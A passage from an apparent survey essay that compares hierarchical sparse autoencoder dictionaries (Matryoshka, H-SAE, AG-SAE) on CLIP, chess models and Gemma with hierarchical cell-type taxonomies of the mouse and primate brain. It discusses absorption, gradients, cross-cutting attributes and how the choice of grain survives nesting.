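| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
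| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain TopK dictionary did surprisingly well. The graph included about a third of its latents, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. Nothing in its training encourages a hierarchy, so these groups are better evidence of a real hierarchy than the same groups would be in a dictionary designed to produce them. However, parent latents were seldom active at the same time as any of their children.

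Nested dictionaries gave a graph half that size. Its latents scored close to chance on coherence, and child latents were about as likely to be more general than their parents as more specific. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nesting reduces absorption but limits joint activation to rather abstract latents. These results are evidence against the idea that nested dictionaries automatically yield categories and subtypes, at least for images. However, the experiment omitted the auxiliary loss that usually keeps latents from dying, and the dictionaries were about a tenth the size of the largest ones for Gemma 2 2B.

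Training with nested sparsity levels produced the only deep hierarchy, even though that loss does not order the latents. Some of the depth may be duplication. For about 1,700 of the model's latents on CLIP, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or a sibling activated both. Children were clearly more specific than their parents only between the first and second levels.

The H-SAE's built-in hierarchy lacked semantic meaning. One parent latent responded coherently to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and one child showed no coherent concept. The researchers attribute this more to the quality of the child latents than to the structure. The researchers' version had only 361 top-level latents, compared with about 16,000 in a version that Muchane and colleagues trained on text, so the larger version may not have the same problem.

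Matching pursuit gave no graph for CLIP, probably because its step-by-step subtraction rarely leaves similar latents active together.

The broad pattern was the same for all three encoders, and changing the threshold made little difference to the ranking of the designs. Grandien and colleagues also adapted the cophenetic correlation to test whether similar latents tend to be close together in the graph. The correlation ranged from 0.02 for EWG-SAE to 0.25 for nested sparsity levels, so the graphs account for only a small part of the similarities among latents.

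### Soft absorption

A link requires the parent to be active whenever the child is, but not at any particular strength. In every design, including both Matryoshka designs, a substantial number of parents became less active as their children became more active. Grandien and colleagues call this a "soft" form of absorption.

Extending an example of ordinary absorption from Shi and colleagues shows how this can happen. Let the input be $p+sc$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and child features and $s$ is the strength of the child. Suppose the child latent's direction has picked up a little of the parent, so that it is $c+\delta p$. If the parent latent has an activation of $1-\delta s$ and the child latent has an activation of $s$, the reconstruction is

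$$(1-\delta s)\,p+s\,(c+\delta p)=p+sc,$$

which is perfect for any $\delta$. With $\delta=0.3$ and child strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the parent's activation is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Coverage stays at 100%, yet the parent fades as the child grows.

Two latents are active in each case, so limiting only the number of active latents does not favor $\delta=0$. A penalty of $\lambda$ on total activation favors a larger $\delta$, because this lowers the parent's activation by $\delta s$. A Matryoshka prefix that contains only the parent counteracts this, because its squared error grows by $(\delta s)^2$. But when $\delta s$ is less than $\lambda$, that increase is smaller than the $\lambda\delta s$ reduction in the penalty. Under such a penalty, nesting can limit soft absorption without removing it.

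Someone who treats a parent latent's activation as the strength of evidence for a category would conclude that the clearest examples of a subtype are the weakest examples of the category.

### Billiard tables and swimming pools

The "pool" latent groups billiards with swimming pools and fishing ponds. This odd grouping is useful evidence because a researcher who wanted a tidy hierarchy would not have put billiard tables next to ponds. Neither the sparse autoencoder's loss nor the rule for drawing links uses English spelling, so the grouping probably comes from CLIP itself, through the captions it learned from.

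An unexpected grouping with a good explanation can thus be stronger evidence than a sensible one. In the same study, a latent for birds also covered angels, presumably because of the wings. If the "pool" parent comes from captions, a dictionary trained on DINOv2 should lack it but might still group angels with birds. Grandien and colleagues compare the encoders by their overall scores and do not check whether individual groups appear in both, so this prediction remains untested.

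This is also a single example, chosen because it was interesting. Another parent, which an automatic naming method labelled "moroccan", had children that were mostly noise, including some that responded to placeholder graphics.

### Chess and Othello

Models trained on board games are real networks with known features. A model trained only on records of chess games has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, and researchers can compute the true position at every move. Bussmann and colleagues used two measures. Feature coverage, which is unrelated to activation coverage, is how well individual latents identify properties of the board. Board reconstruction is how much of the position one can work out from the latents.

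Matryoshka dictionaries did about as well as four other designs on both measures with up to about 150 active latents, and somewhat worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 entries. That may explain the worse results above 150, but not the lack of any advantage when few latents were active, where all the designs performed best.

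The test can detect large differences. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, while dictionaries trained on the same network with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.98 on both measures, so the activations did contain the relevant information.

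The most likely reason for the tie is that these properties have little hierarchy. "A knight on this square" is about as specific as "a rook on that one", so no general latent is at risk of absorption. The result suggests that nesting doesn't help recover a flat list of features. This is consistent with the toy tree result, where nesting did help, because the researchers had built a hierarchy into that data.

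### Right angles in Gemma

Other researchers have looked for hierarchy in language models without using sparse autoencoders. At the last layer, a language model scores each token by multiplying its activations with a vector for that token. Write $g(y)$ for the vector of token $y$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the log odds between two tokens by

$$\alpha\,v\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big).$$

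Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reasoned that a vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. The "animal" vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". By the same reasoning, it must be perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal", which distinguishes mammals from other animals. The H-SAE builds on this idea.

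They tested it on Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated a vector for each group from some of its words. The held-out words scored close to 1 along their group's vector, as the theory predicts, and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors. Tests on Llama 3 8B gave similar results, as did tests of the predicted right angles.

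In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that such right angles appear almost everywhere. They ran the same code on words for emotions and found "joy" roughly perpendicular to "sadness", though one would expect them to be opposites. They also found right angles for categories filled with random objects and for a model with random token vectors.

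The arithmetic behind the objection is short. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Take any group of $k$ tokens, however silly, and let $\ell_W$ be the average of their vectors. Let $\ell_Z$ be the average for any subgroup. Then

$$\ell_W\cdot\ell_Z=\frac1k=\ell_W\cdot\ell_W,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_W\cdot(\ell_Z-\ell_W)=0.$$

If the letters a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant", the vector for "blegg" is perpendicular to the difference between the two. (The worked example by Golechha and colleagues uses the sum instead of the average, which gives −2, but the scaling that Park and colleagues prescribe gives zero.)

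Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But the analysis begins by *whitening* them, which rescales them to have equal variation in every direction and so pushes them apart. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is also typically only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. Training may also make different concepts nearly perpendicular, for reasons given in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024).

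The objection rules out the right angles as evidence, but it does not apply to the test on held-back words. If the word vectors were random, the average of some words in a category would be nearly perpendicular to the rest, so the held-back words would score about 0 instead of 1. The trained model therefore does give words in the same category a shared direction. But the nesting comes from WordNet, where every word on the list for "mammal" is also on the list for "animal". The test shows that the model represents many groups at several levels of generality, but not that it relates them as parent and child.

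Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, tested the order of the levels, which is harder to get by accident. They started from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", let $f_0$ be a word's co-occurrence score with itself, $f_2$ its score with its sibling, and $f_4$ its score with a word on the other branch. In word vectors built from these scores, the variance along the contrast between plants and animals is $f_0+f_2-2f_4$, and along the contrast between flower and tree it is $f_0-f_2$. The broader contrast therefore accounts for more variance whenever siblings occur together more often than words on different branches ($f_2>f_4$). They prove that the same coarse-to-fine order holds in larger balanced trees.

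They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The main directions of variation matched the prediction far better than shuffled labels did, both in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B. This is the best evidence here that a language model contains nested structure. The sampling somewhat favoured this result, because the researchers left out ambiguous words and gave every word a single parent even where WordNet gives several.

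However, counts of word pairs are enough to produce the pattern, and they also reproduce the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy. A Matryoshka autoencoder trained on activations with this structure would likewise tend to put broad contrasts first, because they account for more variance. The dictionary's order would then reflect word statistics in the text. But the experiments concern the vectors of single words at the model's output, while researchers mostly train sparse autoencoders on middle layers, so the results can't confirm any particular link between latents.

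### Random networks and repeated training

If a hierarchy describes what a network has learned, it should disappear when the network's weights are random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and others, 2025) reports that some common measures of latent quality fail this kind of test. Human annotators did no better in a study of the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues describe. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated one of the model's coordinates, and in 82% of the sets for random directions.

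Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but froze parts of the sparse autoencoder at their random starting values, or barely let them move. These partly frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single latent was used to identify a known property of the text, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. Plausible labels for a parent latent and its children are therefore weak evidence that either corresponds to a feature of the network. The result doesn't mean that training is useless, because the unfrozen parts could still learn.

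Grandien and colleagues took the random links they used for comparison from the same trained encoders. They did not include a control that builds the same graph for an encoder with random weights. Some groups might well appear in that graph too, because photographs of swimming pools, for example, resemble one another in their raw pixels.

Evidence from repeated training is mixed. The graphs had nearly the same number of latents and parents in all three runs, but the links could still have differed. Separate runs shared nearly all their latents in the small dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, but fewer than a third in the large ones of Paulo and Belrose. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others that helps explain the difference. In that work, latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction. The unstable ones mostly responded to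 rare surface details, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time.

For a hierarchy, this would mean that a parent could be stable across runs while its children were not. Each run might divide the same region of activations differently, much as different clusterings cut a gradient of cells at different points. Finding the same parents with the same children in independent runs would be good evidence against that possibility, and it would be easy to check.

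### Does the model use the parent?

A model's activations can contain a structure that the model doesn't use. GPT-2 Small, for instance, arranges the days of the week in a circle, but Shi and colleagues note that it answered only 8 of 49 questions involving days correctly. They similarly argue that Matryoshka training supplies a hierarchy in advance and doesn't establish that the model uses it.

The clearest causal evidence for a parent feature comes from an ordinary dictionary with absorption. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chanin and others on Gemma 2 2B, in which a latent for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short", but a latent for "short" itself did. Removing the "short" latent's contribution lowered the model's preference for S over other letters in a spelling task by more than 6 in log odds, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After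 the researchers took only the "begins with S" direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had any effect.

The model therefore used the general feature on this word, even though the general latent was inactive. In this case the parent feature was real, but the wrong latent represented it. This supports the reasoning behind Matryoshka training, although the evidence comes from one latent in one dictionary.

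Evidence that the model treats the children separately is scarcer. One GPT-2 Small dictionary split a single two-valued feature, the order of two names in a sentence, across at least ten latents. These latents responded to small, mostly separate sets of sentences, and the sets had no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents play different roles in the model.

Bussmann and colleagues removed latents in two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka dictionaries scored better in both, but the tests measure the effect on separately trained classifiers instead of the model's own output. In a later audit, Chanin recommends against using either test. On spurious correlation removal, a dictionary that contained correct features with their exact values ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The low absorption scores for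 Matryoshka dictionaries don't depend on these tests.

The effect of an intervention at the last layer follows from the formula for log odds. If the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "bird", adding the "animal" vector doesn't change the odds of "mammal" relative to "bird". This describes how the output would respond to an intervention, but leaves open whether earlier layers ever compute "animal" and then refine it.

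To find out, a researcher would have to intervene in the middle of the network. Removing a parent's direction should change the model's behaviour on the inputs of all its children while preserving the differences among them, and removing a child's direction should leave the general category intact. The researcher should also remove an unrelated latent of equal frequency and strength for comparison, since the flat control shows that such a latent can occupy the same place in the order. For example, removing the "pool" latent's direction from CLIP's representation of a billiard table should weaken the match with captions that say "pool table" more than the match with captions that say "billiards".

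## Cross-cutting attributes and gradients that a tree cannot hold

A billiard table belongs under both "pool", because of its English name, and "table", but a tree allows it only one parent. The same problem arises with neurons when their location, chemistry and ancestry place them in different groups. In that case no tree can reproduce the distances between types, as in the earlier example of two crossed attributes. Gradients are a separate problem, because any border drawn through a smooth series divides close neighbours.

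### Transmitter, region and origin

Yao and colleagues gave the HY Gnrh1 Glut neurons their own class in the Allen taxonomy. These neurons lie in the hypothalamus, release glutamate, and come from the olfactory epithelium, the lining of the embryo's nose. Grouping by location would put them with other neurons in the hypothalamus, grouping by transmitter would put them with glutamate neurons all over the brain, and grouping by origin would separate them from both.

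The table uses examples from the atlas to show what would happen if a single attribute defined the top level.

| Top level | Brings together | Separates |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | All the dopamine clusters, now spread over 15 subclasses | 12 noradrenaline clusters from the 14 glutamate clusters in their subclass |
| Region | All the neurons of the thalamus | Inhibitory neurons of the thalamic reticular nucleus from close relatives in the hypothalamus |
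| Origin | Inhibitory neurons from the medial ganglionic eminence, whether they settled in the cortex or the striatum | Inhibitory neurons from the medial and caudal eminences that share the same areas of cortex |

Grouping clusters by transmitter would not give every cluster a single place in the tree. Of the 39 dopamine clusters in the main dopamine subclass, 35 also release glutamate, GABA (the brain's main inhibitory transmitter) or both. The 14 that release all three would each need three parents.

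In the midbrain, pons and medulla, Yao and colleagues defined classes by combining region and transmitter, so each region has one large glutamate class and one GABA class. As a result, no group at any level contains all the neurons of the medulla, and none contains all the GABA neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain. Yet the expression of some genes follows these missing groups. Hox genes mark neurons in both medulla classes, while *Pax2* and *Pax8* distinguish the GABA neurons there from the glutamate ones. The researchers conclude that transcription factors can define a cell type by intersection, with one set specifying molecular identity and another specifying location.

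A tree can also use different attributes on different branches. In the motor cortex, Callaway and colleagues grouped inhibitory neurons into subclasses by developmental origin, but excitatory neurons by layer and by where their fibres go. This works as long as one attribute dominates within each branch, but "subclass" then has two meanings in the same cortical area.

### Neighbourhoods and the constellation diagram

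The seven neighbourhoods of the Allen atlas group together some related cells that are in separate classes. Four of the 34 classes belong to two neighbourhoods each. One of these classes contains inhibitory neurons from the striatum, the pallidum and the front of the hypothalamus. Yao and colleagues put it with both the inhibitory neurons of the forebrain and the neurons of the hypothalamus because it resembles both.

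Immaturity cuts across the tree in a different way. In adult mice, some new neurons become excitatory cells in the hippocampus, and others migrate to the olfactory bulb and become inhibitory. The two populations share gene expression typical of young neurons, but the taxonomy places each with the mature cells it will become. Both appear together in a neighbourhood that also includes the non-neuronal cells.

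The neighbourhoods follow different rules in different brain regions. In the midbrain and hindbrain they separate glutamate neurons from GABA neurons, but in the hypothalamus a single neighbourhood contains both. They are convenient for selecting related cells to study more closely, but a second hierarchy built on them would have the same conflicts as the first.

The constellation diagram has no levels. It shows each subclass as a circle, positioned according to a UMAP. For every cell, the software finds the 15 nearest neighbours in expression and records which subclasses they belong to. It connects two subclasses if one has more than 5% of its neighbours in the other, and the width of the line at each end shows the share from that side. For example, if subclass A has 1,000 cells, it has 15,000 neighbours. If 1,200 of them belong to subclass B, A's share is 8%, so the software draws a line.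 If B has 20,000 cells and also has 1,200 neighbours in A, its share is 0.4%, and the line tapers almost to nothing at B's end.

The diagram can link a subclass to several others, including subclasses in different classes, so it can show a transitional type that the tree assigns to one side. It doesn't show which attribute two subclasses share, and it misses similarities that don't make cells close overall. For instance, two groups of dopamine neurons in distant parts of the brain may share the genes for making dopamine but differ in so many others that no cell in one group is among the nearest neighbours of a cell in the other.

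Yao and colleagues explain that the relationships between cell types are both hierarchical and multidimensional, because a cell's gene expression reflects its connections, function and current state as well as its type. They acknowledge that neither a tree nor a flat map can capture all of these relationships.

### Red triangles

A sparse autoencoder can represent crossed attributes with separate latents. The latents for "red" and "triangle" can both be active on a red triangle, and neither needs a parent. But if the dictionary also has a latent for "red triangle", the latents are difficult to arrange in a tree, because the combination has to go under either the colour or the shape.

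The online tool of Bussmann and colleagues makes that choice automatically by displaying each latent only under its best-matching parent. Shen and colleagues applied the tool's linking rule between the blocks of a Matryoshka dictionary, once keeping every qualifying parent and once keeping only the best. They then sampled latents with one parent and tested whether that parent predicted the child's contribution to the reconstruction better than the alternatives did. The pass rate was 60% in the full graph and 48% in the tree. The share of links that a language model judged meaningful fell from 30% to 24%. The rates were probably lower in the tree because its sample includes latents that had lost their other parents. But the rates are low in both versions, so many of the links were probably wrong even in the full graph.

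### Comparing whole sets of parents

The Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder, or AG-SAE, of Shen and colleagues allows a latent to have no parent, one, or up to three. It evaluates each set of parents as a whole instead of adding links one at a time. For a child $c$ and a proposed set $P$, the score is

$$S(c,P)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_c d_c-\sum_{p\in P}f_p d_p\big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_c d_c\rVert^2},$$

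where $f_i d_i$ is what latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction and the averages run over inputs on which the child is active. The score is 1 if the parents' contributions add up to the child's, and 0 for an empty set. On language models, AG-SAE uses several dictionaries that each reconstruct the input alone, so latents in different dictionaries can describe the same content.

For example, suppose a latent for triangular red warning signs contributes $r+t+0.5u$, where $r$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors for red and triangle, and $u$ represents whatever is specific to warning signs.

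| Proposed parents | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Red alone, or triangle alone | 0.44 |
| Red and triangle | 0.89 |
| Red, triangle and an unrelated latent of length 1 | 0.44 |

The sum has no adjustable weights, so an irrelevant parent lowers the score. A set must score at least 0.001 higher than all its subsets and every rival set of the same size. All its members must also be active together on at least 40% of the child's inputs.

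Finally, the child has to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents can do. Without the $u$ term, the pair would score a perfect 1, but AG-SAE would reject the pair because the child would be redundant. A latent that is purely "red plus triangle", the typical product of feature composition, therefore does not get both parents. If red contributed slightly more than triangle, red alone could pass all the tests and become the only parent, which is the distortion the method is meant to prevent.

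Once it has a graph, AG-SAE continues training with a loss that favours the chosen links. It counteracts absorption by moving content from child latents back to the parents it came from, and it adds latents where errors persist. It then chooses every parent set again. In the last round on Gemma 2 2B, only 3% of the sets changed.

Shen and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. They also included 32 false relations, such as links to grandparents and sets with one parent missing. AG-SAE recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 false relations. The HSAE of Luo and others recovered ten parent sets, eight of which were empty because the features had no parent. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, which shows that finding the features isn't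 enough to determine how they relate.

The test suited AG-SAE because a child could occur only when all its parents did, as the method assumes, and the data had as many dimensions as features. Methods limited to one parent could not succeed on the eight two-parent sets, so their failure on most of the single-parent sets is more informative.

On Gemma 2 2B, AG-SAE found parents for 7,091 of 30,720 latents, and 24% of those had more than one. Almost two-thirds of all the latents had neither parents nor children. In 28% of the links, the parent came from a larger dictionary than its child, so dictionary size is an unreliable guide to which latent is more general. Among latents with parents, the share with more than one was 25% with biomedical text and 33% in a Qwen model with larger dictionaries.

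One child latent responds to mentions of appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents respond to appellate language, to forms of the word "appeal" (including non-legal uses), and to the parties in litigation. All three parents were active simultaneously at 448 positions in the test text, and the child was active at 442 of these, but it was active at no more than 38% of any single parent's positions. With weights fitted on separate data, the three parents together explained 55% of the child's contribution, compared with 25% for the best single parent. The researchers chose this example because its vocabulary is easy to interpret.

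The broader evaluation applied three tests to a sample of links, using new data. Among latents with several parents, 97% passed the prediction test and 92% added something beyond their parents. AG-SAE selects parents by rules much like these two tests, so the high scores are unsurprising. In the third, more independent test, a language model judged whether the parents' labels together covered the child's meaning. It accepted 75% of the parent sets from AG-SAE, compared with 58% for ordinary dictionaries linked after training and 35% for the Matryoshka dictionary.

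In an experiment with one fixed dictionary, comparing complete sets instead of building them one link at a time raised the pass rate on the prediction test from 35% to 66%.

AG-SAE's latents also influenced Gemma more than an ordinary dictionary's did. Removing the main latent for a word's first letter lowered the model's score for that letter, relative to other letters, by 3.9 points with AG-SAE and 3.2 with the ordinary dictionary. This result concerns the quality of individual latents and doesn't test whether suppressing a parent affects the inputs of its children.

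### Gradients among cells

Callaway and colleagues describe a MERFISH map of about 300,000 cells in and around the mouse motor cortex. Many clusters of excitatory neurons occupy narrow bands of depth, often with no sharp borders between them. The intratelencephalic neurons, the largest group, form a mostly continuous series in which gene expression changes gradually with depth. If an analyst splits such a series in the middle, nearly identical cells on either side of the cut are assigned to different types, while the less similar cells at the two ends of each half share a type.

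The Patch-seq recordings from the same region fit this pattern, since cell shape and electrical behaviour differed clearly between broad families but often changed gradually within them. Scala and colleagues (2021) report these recordings in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* and compare the tree of cortical cell types to a banana tree, which has a few large leaves, rather than an olive tree with many small ones. Some of the variation within single types could come from the recording method or each cell's exact position, but they found clear cases in which it followed differences in gene expression.

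The banana tree describes the motor cortex better than the whole brain, where gradients also cross the borders between classes, the highest level of the taxonomy. Yao and colleagues found that both glutamate and GABA neurons in and around the hypothalamus change gradually from front to back, and they divided this gradient into classes. A border between classes can therefore be as arbitrary as one between clusters.

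Treating the groups as separate can make them look more distinct than they are. The MERFISH panel measured only 500 genes, so the researchers estimated thousands of others from the most similar sequenced cells. They considered using only sequenced cells from the same cluster or subclass, but found that this erased the transitions and exaggerated the differences between types, so they began with all the cells and refined the estimates in stages. Replacing cells with cluster averages in a later analysis risks the same exaggeration.

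### Gradients among latents

Networks can also represent a property as a position along a curve. GPT-2 Small, for example, places the seven days of the week on a circle. A property such as the time of day can take any position on a circle, so a sparse autoencoder has no obvious set of latents to find for it.

Suppose the property is a point on a circle of radius 1, with every position equally likely. If only one latent can be active at a time, $n$ evenly spaced latents each cover an arc, and the average squared error is

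$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The remaining error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen. Each doubling removes about three-quarters of the error, so a larger dictionary can always reduce it further by dividing the circle more finely. This splitting reveals no new features and has no natural stopping point.

Three latents could reconstruct the circle perfectly if two could be active at once. But each would be active over two-thirds of the circle, so it would act as a coordinate rather than a detector for a particular time of day. A sparsity penalty favours the arcs, which are also easier to label.

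Whether the arcs nest depends on chance. Suppose a small dictionary cuts the circle into four arcs centred on 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and a larger one cuts it into eight. If the eight arcs are centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, four of them each lie inside a large arc and the other four straddle a border. Turning the eight arcs by 22.5° makes all of them nest, even though the property being divided is the same.

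Bussmann and colleagues' linking rule would give each straddling latent a score of about 0.70 with both of its large neighbours, above their threshold of 0.6. Some latents with two parents may therefore come from gradients rather than crossed attributes. AG-SAE would avoid this mistake because it requires both parents to be active together, and the large arcs are never active together.

Distances don't always distinguish the two structures either. If four points are spaced evenly around a ring, neighbours are 1 step apart along it and opposite points are 2 steps apart. The four neuron types with two crossed attributes had the same distances.

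One remedy is to represent a property by a small subspace instead of a single direction. A position within the subspace could then encode the time of day, and the dictionary would need only one entry for it. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal of this kind by Dalili and Mahdavi among methods for making latents more stable and less redundant.

### The tree as an index

Yao and colleagues defend their four levels as a useful general framework, and the defence is persuasive for finding cells. Every cluster has one place in the tree, and the published table also lists its transmitters, marker genes and approximate location. A biologist can therefore collect all the dopamine clusters without moving any of them in the tree. The Allen Institute's software for labelling new cells also uses the hierarchy, assigning each cell to a class, then a subclass, then a cluster, based on the genes that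 best separate the options at each step. To measure confidence, it can repeat the assignment 100 times with random subsets of the genes and report how often each label comes up. Cells near a border between types should get divided results, so users can at least see where the border is.

The tree does more harm when people draw conclusions from it. Someone who tests a drug on the midbrain dopamine class and reports its effect on dopamine neurons in general has left out 28 dopamine clusters in 14 other subclasses. Anyone who consults the published table can avoid this mistake, but only for attributes that biologists already knew to record.

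Researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover which properties a network represents, so they have no table of attributes to consult. If a tree shows "red triangle" only under "red", a reader has no reason to look for the shape. Showing the second parent, "triangle", is therefore more important than in a cell taxonomy, provided that the link is real.

Allowing more parents also creates more ways to fit noise. For each child, AG-SAE searches a shortlist of 12 candidates, which gives 12 options if the child has a single parent and 298 if it can have up to three. It sets its score threshold just above the 99th percentile of scores for deliberately wrong sets. If every wrong set had an independent 1% chance of passing, about 11% of latents would have at least one false option with single parents, and 95% would with sets of up to three. The chances aren't independent because the sets overlap,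 and the later tests remove many false options. Still, about a third of the sets with several parents failed at least one of the three tests on new data.

In the synthetic data, AG-SAE did not assign a second parent to any of the eight features with only one true parent. That is encouraging, but the data had only 24 features, while the shortlists for Gemma come from more than 30,000 latents. Repeating the test at that size, with a tree as the true structure, would show how many false second parents the method produces.

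## Which choices of grain remain after nesting

Nesting looks like a direct answer to granularity dependence. The argument goes like this:

1. Granularity dependence does harm because an analyst has to pick one grain and loses what the others would have shown.
2. A nested scheme keeps several grains.
3. So an analyst who uses a nested scheme doesn't have to pick.

A taxonomy with several levels for the blood cells that Zappia and Oshlack clustered would serve both a researcher testing a drug on memory T cells and one testing it on CD4 T cells in general. But picking a single grain causes only part of the harm. A nested scheme includes few of the possible grains, and most analyses still need a single one.

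### Borders that nesting doesn't fix

A grouping at any grain can mislead if a border is in the wrong place. If an analyst cuts a gradient of cells at an arbitrary point, adding coarser and finer levels doesn't correct the cut. Nesting can make the error worse, because every border between classes is also a border between subclasses, supertypes and clusters. Two nearly identical neurons on either side of a class border in the hypothalamus have different labels at all four levels.

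Nesting also removes a warning sign. Zappia and Oshlack became suspicious of fine clusters that mixed members of several coarse ones, but the Allen taxonomy can't contain such clusters. Similarly, a researcher who trains separate dictionaries of different sizes can check whether a latent from the small one reappears in the large one. A Matryoshka dictionary always passes this check for its first 2,048 latents, because every longer prefix contains them. To look for such mismatches, an analyst has to repeat the whole procedure with different settings and compare the results.

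### A few levels out of many

The mouse taxonomy has no level between 34 groups and 338. Yao and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm at five resolutions and used two of them for the upper levels. Other atlases have different levels.

| Taxonomy | Groups at each level |
|---|---|
| Mouse brain, version in the methylation study | 32 classes, 306 subclasses, 1,045 supertypes, 5,200 clusters |
| Mouse brain, published atlas | 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes, 5,322 clusters |
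| Mouse brain, later consensus | 43 classes, 414 subclasses, 1,386 supertypes, 6,721 clusters |
| Human brain | 31 superclusters, 461 clusters, 3,313 subclusters |
| Primate basal ganglia | 4 neighbourhoods, 12 classes, 36 subclasses, 61 groups |

The methylation study by Liu and colleagues and the atlas by Yao and colleagues both appeared on December 13, 2023, but the methylation study used an earlier version of the taxonomy. Between the two versions, clusters increased by 2%, subclasses by 10% and supertypes by 15%. The 122 additional clusters can't account for all 156 additional supertypes, and the average supertype shrank from 5.0 clusters to 4.4. The intermediate levels therefore changed more than the clusters did, as one might expect because experts revised those levels by hand.

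The later consensus taxonomy from the Allen Institute has at least 15% more groups at every level, though it also covers more cells.

The human brain atlas that Siletti and others published in 2023 has three levels, and its "clusters" are the middle one. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain 10x RNA-seq clustering analysis and annotation* warns that the word has more than one meaning. Comparing the 461 human clusters with the 5,322 mouse clusters would set the middle level of one taxonomy against the finest level of the other. Comparing the finest levels, 3,313 in humans and 5,322 in mice, wouldn't show that mice have more kinds of brain cell, because the two projects sampled and clustered the cells differently.

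The most recent example covers the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement and habits. In *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025) clustered 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets separately for each species, then organised the clusters into a shared hierarchy. In this atlas the neighbourhoods are the top level of the hierarchy, whereas in the mouse atlas they are not part of it.

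The 61 groups are the finest level that the three species share. This justifies the grain better than a clustering resolution would, because each group has to be recognisable in all three species. However, the researchers also used the comparison between species to refine cluster borders, and took some distinctions from earlier literature. Part of the agreement between species therefore results from how the researchers chose the groups.

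A hierarchy also has to place one distinction above another. Most medium spiny neurons, which make up about 75% of the neurons in the primate basal ganglia, carry either the D1 or the D2 dopamine receptor. They lie in either the dorsal (upper) or the ventral (lower) part of the striatum. When Johansen and colleagues clustered the groups using every gene with a direct counterpart in the other species, ventral neurons separated from dorsal ones. When they used only transcription factors, the main split was between D1 and D2. The taxonomy has subclasses for D1 and D2 and separates dorsal from ventral within them, so a researcher studying ventral medium spiny neurons in general has no single group to use at any level.

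### Where the finest level stops

Adding levels above the clusters doesn't settle how fine the clusters should be. For example, one of the first large single-cell studies found three types of somatostatin interneuron, a kind of inhibitory neuron in the cortex, and a later study of the visual cortex found six. According to *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, the number kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next as laboratories sequenced more cells from more regions, to the "bewilderment and some consternation" of researchers in the field.

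Some of the new types are probably real. Johansen and colleagues split acetylcholine-releasing neurons in the basal ganglia into three groups that earlier mouse and human atlases had combined, and the three differ in location as well as gene expression. But nothing marks the point where further splitting stops being worthwhile.

The Allen Institute acknowledges that researchers can't reliably identify some of its clusters in new data, because those clusters cut through gradients or lack distinctive marker genes. It publishes test results for its taxonomies so users can see where these problems occur.

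Nothing about a Matryoshka dictionary also identifies 65,536 latents as the right size to stop at. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 Small experiments, reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

### Changing the prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues tested how much the design of the nesting matters. They trained new dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 200 million tokens, changing one part of the standard design at a time. The standard design uses five fixed prefixes with equal weights. In the table, "Gemma's predictions" means how well Gemma predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations.

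| Change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefixes | Gemma's predictions | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |
| Ten prefixes | Absorption, slightly | Gemma's predictions, automated interpretability |
| Weights based on size | Gemma's predictions | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |
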